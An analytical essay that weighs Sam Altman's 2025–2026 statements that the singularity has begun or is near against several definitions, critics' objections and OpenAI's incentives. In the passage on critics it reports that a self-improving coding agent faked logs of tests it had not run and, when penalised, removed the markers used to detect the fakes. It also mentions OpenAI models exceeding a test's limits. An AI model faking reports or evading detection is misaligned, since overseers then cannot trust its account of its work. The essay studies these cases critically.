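Sam Altman has said three different things about how close the singularity is. In June 2025 he wrote that takeoff had started. In July 2026 he said that people were now in the singularity, and in December 2026 that they were on the eve of it. Unlike the AI Futures Project, he gave no milestones or probabilities, so readers have to work out what he meant and what would show him to be wrong. His statements matter because he runs OpenAI and sees models before the public does, but his company also gains or loses by what people believe about AI.

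### The essay of June 2025

Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He thought humanity was close to building digital superintelligence but had not built it yet.

Altman's evidence was mostly that AI was feeding back into its own development. Scientists were telling him that AI made them two or three times as productive, and AI researchers were using it to build better AI. He called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and distinguished it from an AI that updates its own code with no human help. He also described a loop in which the value AI creates pays for more data centres, and a future one in which robots mine minerals and run the factories that build more robots.

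Altman wrote that the rate of progress would "obviously be quite different" if researchers could do a decade's work in a year or a month, which would be speed-ups of 10 and 120 times. In the AI 2027 scenario, research passes the 120-times speed-up in the autumn of 2027, shortly before superintelligence arrives. Forecasters disagree mostly about whether such speed-ups will happen.

The essay borrows words from all three of Yudkowsky's schools, but its argument is about accelerating change. Altman describes an exponential curve that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, although "it's one smooth curve". This describes exponential growth well, but it undermines his opening sentence. If the curve looks the same from every point, including 1985, no one can tell from its shape that takeoff has just started. An exponential curve also has no finite-time singularity.

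The event horizon better fits Altman's main point that people will hardly notice the singularity, because "wonders become routine, and then table stakes". A traveller who falls into a very large black hole notices nothing special on crossing the horizon. But the traveller can never turn back, and by December 2026 Altman was asking for limits on AI, which would make little sense if humanity had passed a point of no return in 2025.

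The essay makes some predictions for specific years. Altman said that AI agents were already doing "real cognitive work" in 2025, that systems able to find novel insights would likely arrive in 2026, and that robots able to do tasks in the real world might follow in 2027. The 2026 prediction has come true, since AI systems proved several long-standing conjectures that year, but it is too early to judge the prediction about robots.

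Altman's predictions could have proved false, which is to his credit, but that would not have shown that takeoff hadn't started, because he did not say what level of ability it starts from or how fast AI must then improve. By Christiano's test, which is based on world output, takeoff had not started in 2025 and still has not. Davidson's takeoff starts when AI could readily do a fifth of the economy's cognitive tasks. That may already have happened, but it is hard to measure.

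### The podcast of July 2026

Altman made the second statement on *Relentless*, a podcast of interviews with company founders, in the episode *Sam Altman - How to Start a Startup* (Morse, 2026). "We are now, like, in the singularity," he said. According to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), he added that he and his colleagues used to discuss this moment at the lunch table "in a very not-serious way", and that he expected it to be hugely positive for the world. He named no event or measurement that marked the start.

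Reporters had to decide for themselves what Altman meant by the singularity, and they interpreted it differently. ABC News took him to mean that AI could now improve itself, which is close to Good's intelligence explosion. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, took the singularity to be the point where AI surpasses humans, though AI could reach either threshold without reaching the other.

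The table tests his sentence against four senses of the word.

| Sense | What "in the singularity" would mean | What would show it false | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology improves faster than it used to | Progress slows for several years | True, but Kurzweil could have said it in 2001 |
| Limit to prediction | Minds that people can't understand drive events | Experts can follow what AI discovers, and short-range forecasts stay as accurate as before | Not so far: mathematicians can follow AI's proofs |
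| Intelligence explosion | AI improves AI in a chain that sustains itself | Progress fades unless companies keep adding people and chips | Probably not yet, though AI already speeds up some research |
| Finite-time singularity | Nothing, because a single instant has no inside | Doubling times stop shrinking | Altman gives no date to check |

Altman's statement is true in the weakest sense and doubtful or empty in the others. OpenAI's plans are evidence against the reading that an intelligence explosion has begun. In April, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the company's chief scientist had set 2028 as the target for a fully autonomous AI researcher. An Anthropic co-founder expected a decision between 2027 and 2030 on whether to let AI improve itself recursively. If those dates are roughly right, people were still doing an essential part of AI research in July 2026.

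### The podcast of December 2026

On 6 December the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz released an interview with Altman on its podcast, *The a16z Show*. He said that "the SF crowd", meaning people in San Francisco's technology business, were right that "we are on the eve of the singularity". The Express Tribune's *OpenAI CEO says humanity on 'eve of singularity'* (2026) covers the remark alongside the two earlier ones and reports that rapid gains in AI's mathematical abilities had changed his mind about self-improving systems.

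Altman was much more worried than he had been in July. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) quotes him as saying that his confidence that "full RSI" (recursive self-improvement) could be started without anything going wrong for people was "not super-high". *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he called himself a natural-born accelerationist and regretted having to support a cap.

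A week before the podcast, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggested limiting how much smarter than people AI may become. On the podcast, Altman also asked for shared limits on how fast AI may improve itself. A speed limit would only delay the arrival of AI that nobody understands unless there were also a ceiling on its intelligence. With only a ceiling, companies could race up to it and have little time to discover that it was too high. Both limits require a way to measure AI, and the ceiling also requires a way to compare it with people.

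Altman's reason for the ceiling comes straight from Vinge's limit to prediction. He wants people to be able to "still understand and make good predictions about the future", and he thinks things people can't understand may be harder to control. Vinge expected humanity to pass this limit, but Altman treats it as one that companies and governments could choose not to cross, at least for now. He doesn't think the ceiling has to be permanent, because he expects people to get smarter too.

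The December statement therefore fits two senses, the intelligence explosion and the limit to prediction. It is also easier to test than the July one, because something said to be on its eve should happen before long. Altman expects the next generation of models, given enough computing power and a "data loop of some sort", to invent things that were impossible to invent before. His examples run from video games and chip designs to "maybe space elevators or nanobots". A new video game would be very weak evidence compared with a space elevator, so the result of the test depends heavily on which inventions count.

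A fair test would be to list in advance inventions that engineers consider decades away, and check whether the new models produce any within two or three years. Altman gave no such list. He said that the order of the inventions would probably be very unpredictable but that "the trend seems certain", and Sanders reports that he could not make a confident prediction about 2029. He also acknowledged that experts disagree about how much AI can speed up biology, where experiments are slow and data are limited.

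Altman said that AI will be "massively deflationary", so GDP may go down while people live much better. This weakens GDP growth as a test that might have shown he was wrong about the singularity. Economists adjust output for falling prices, so cheaper goods alone wouldn't reduce real GDP, but they struggle to value things that are new or free. If measured growth stayed ordinary for a decade, Altman could still say that the singularity was under way, although there would have been no takeoff by Christiano's definition.

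### "In" and "on the eve of"

The July and December statements contradict each other if "singularity" means the same thing in both. AI became more capable between those months, so if the singularity had begun by July, December could not be its eve.

Altman's July and December statements can both be true if he used "singularity" in two senses. People can live in a period of accelerating change, but not on its eve, because a smooth curve has no day on which it starts. An intelligence explosion may not have begun, and someone who expects one within a year or two could reasonably speak of its eve. On this reading, Altman was talking in July about how fast things were already moving, and in December about what might happen once companies hand AI research over to AI. His remark about pushing the button supports this reading, because his worry suggests he thought it had not yet been pushed.

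But Altman didn't say that he had changed the meaning, and he may simply have been speaking loosely. The "like" in the July sentence doesn't suggest a technical claim, and in December he was agreeing with a phrase other people had used. The essay and the December interview also follow a sensible order, since anything that falls into a black hole crosses the horizon before it reaches the singularity. The July statement doesn't fit that order, and Altman gave the least argument for it.

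### What critics said AI could not do

In the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter answered the July statement with a firm no. They credit Vinge with a precise definition, in which machines exceed human intelligence and improve themselves over and over again, and they argue that today's AI does neither. (Vinge's 1993 essay is less precise than that, and the improvement loop came from Good.)

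Riemer and Peter's main point about self-improvement is that a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves, stay fixed once training ends, so the model learns nothing permanent from the tasks it does. To make it smarter, a company needs another training run, with new data that people have selected and tens of thousands of chips. Riemer and Peter accept that AI helps by generating training data and writing software, but say that people still start every round.

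The first part describes how companies ran their models in 2026, but it is a weak argument against an intelligence explosion. Good's loop can run from one model to its successor, so no model has to change while in use, just as a species evolves without any animal rewriting its own genes.

AI can also improve the software around a fixed model, as *Past the event horizon?* (Kahn, 2025) had described a year earlier. Jeff Clune, an AI researcher, and the Tokyo company Sakana AI built a program that read the logs of its own attempts at a coding test, proposed one change to its code, and tested the result. It kept weaker versions as well as stronger ones, since a weak version sometimes leads to a better one later. After 80 rounds, its score on one coding test had risen from 20% to 50%. On another, its score rose from about 14% to 31%, compared with 16% for the best agent written by people.

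Kahn thought this research supported Altman. It shows that a program can usefully rewrite part of itself, but gains of this kind probably run out if the underlying model never changes, as Ord argued. The program also sometimes faked logs of tests it hadn't run, and when the researchers rewarded it for not faking them, it sometimes removed the markers they used to detect the fakes.

Riemer and Peter's point that people start every round is stronger. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both reported that AI development still needs people. But who starts a round matters less than how much of its work needs people, because a person would start even the full self-improvement that worries Altman.

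The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel accepts much of the same evidence. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says that today's models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities, and he rejects the idea that a system like GPT-6 can already automate all office work. A reader who uses AI at work every day told him he saw nothing like the progress Patel described. Patel nevertheless expects superintelligence by 2030. The inability of models to learn on the job is therefore good evidence that the singularity had not arrived in July 2026, but much weaker evidence that it is far away.

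Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group, made a different objection in Quiroz-Gutierrez's article for Fortune. Days before the July podcast, OpenAI had disclosed a security incident in which its models went beyond the limits of a test, and some people took this as a sign of the singularity. Jackson agreed that losing control of AI would be part of the singularity, but said the AI would also have to set its own goals and sustain itself. These models were still trying to complete a task people had given them, and OpenAI could shut them down.

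Riemer and Peter similarly argue that an AI agent has no goal of its own, because the software around it has to feed the goal back in at every step. That is a reasonable description, but an AI could start an intelligence explosion without choosing its own goals if its makers told it to build a better AI. Jackson also sets a stricter condition than Good or Vinge by requiring self-sufficiency. Self-sufficiency would greatly affect whether people could stop an AI, and in late 2026 AI still depends on people for its chips and power.

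Finally, Riemer and Peter reject the question of whether AI surpasses people, because "there is no single ladder" on which to rank both. AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do. This is a problem for definitions of the singularity based on general intelligence, but less so for the intelligence explosion, which requires only that AI be good enough at AI research. It is the biggest problem for Altman's December proposal to limit how much smarter than people AI becomes, since such a limit requires a scale for comparing them.

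### A convenient definition

Many commentators thought that Altman's version of the singularity suited OpenAI well. Faster, Please's *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* called him "hardly a disinterested observer" and noted that even the title of Altman's essay makes superintelligence sound manageable. The newsletter favours fast economic growth, so its suspicion did not come from a dislike of technology. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thanked Altman for sharing his thoughts but complained that he was trying to convince readers that everything would be fine when, by default, it would not be.

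Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) was harsher, comparing many of Altman's statements to sales pitches and summarising the essay as a claim that AI is all upside. That summary isn't quite fair, because Altman also predicts in the essay that whole classes of jobs will disappear, and says the best path is to solve the alignment problem first, by making sure that AI systems act on what people really want over the long term.

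Describing the singularity as gradual helps a company in at least two ways. First, if people expected a sudden break, governments could demand that companies stop before it, but a slow change has no obvious place to stop. Second, a company could announce the singularity in almost any year, because, as Quiroz-Gutierrez points out, each new ability can count as another sign that the transformation has arrived.

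The Atlantic has argued that Altman changed the definition. He did to some extent, but Vinge had already described a gradual version, the soft takeoff. Quiroz-Gutierrez contrasts Altman's slow change with an unmistakable break in Kurzweil's version, but Kurzweil's curve is smooth too. The order of events is new in the July statement. Vinge and Kurzweil both thought the singularity required minds greater than human ones, whereas Altman announced it while his company was still trying to build them.

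There is also a good case that the gradual description is more accurate. AI has improved through one model after another, and people have grown used to each within months. Someone in 2020 might well have expected much more upheaval by the time a machine could prove famous conjectures. The word "singularity" can describe what has happened so far only if it means a slow process.

Both sides expected the calm so far, so it doesn't show which is right. People who predict a sudden break mostly expect it after AI has taken over AI research, which hasn't happened. The two views will give different predictions only when companies need very few people for that research. Altman's smooth curve would look right if AI abilities then kept rising at roughly the earlier pace. If they jumped within weeks, his forecast would have been wrong and dangerously reassuring.

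The charge of self-interest fits Altman's December interview less well. He said he lacked confidence in where his industry was heading, which a chief executive who only wanted to calm the public would be unlikely to say. But he asked for common limits, which would also hold back OpenAI's rivals and so put the company at far less of a disadvantage than slowing down alone. A self-interested motive wouldn't make his claims false, but it would be a reason to ask for evidence, and outsiders have been getting less of it. In Stanford's 2026 AI Index Report, cited by Axios, the average transparency score of leading AI developers fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 in a year. OpenAI could make Altman's claims much easier to check by publishing the generation times that Ord wants companies to report.
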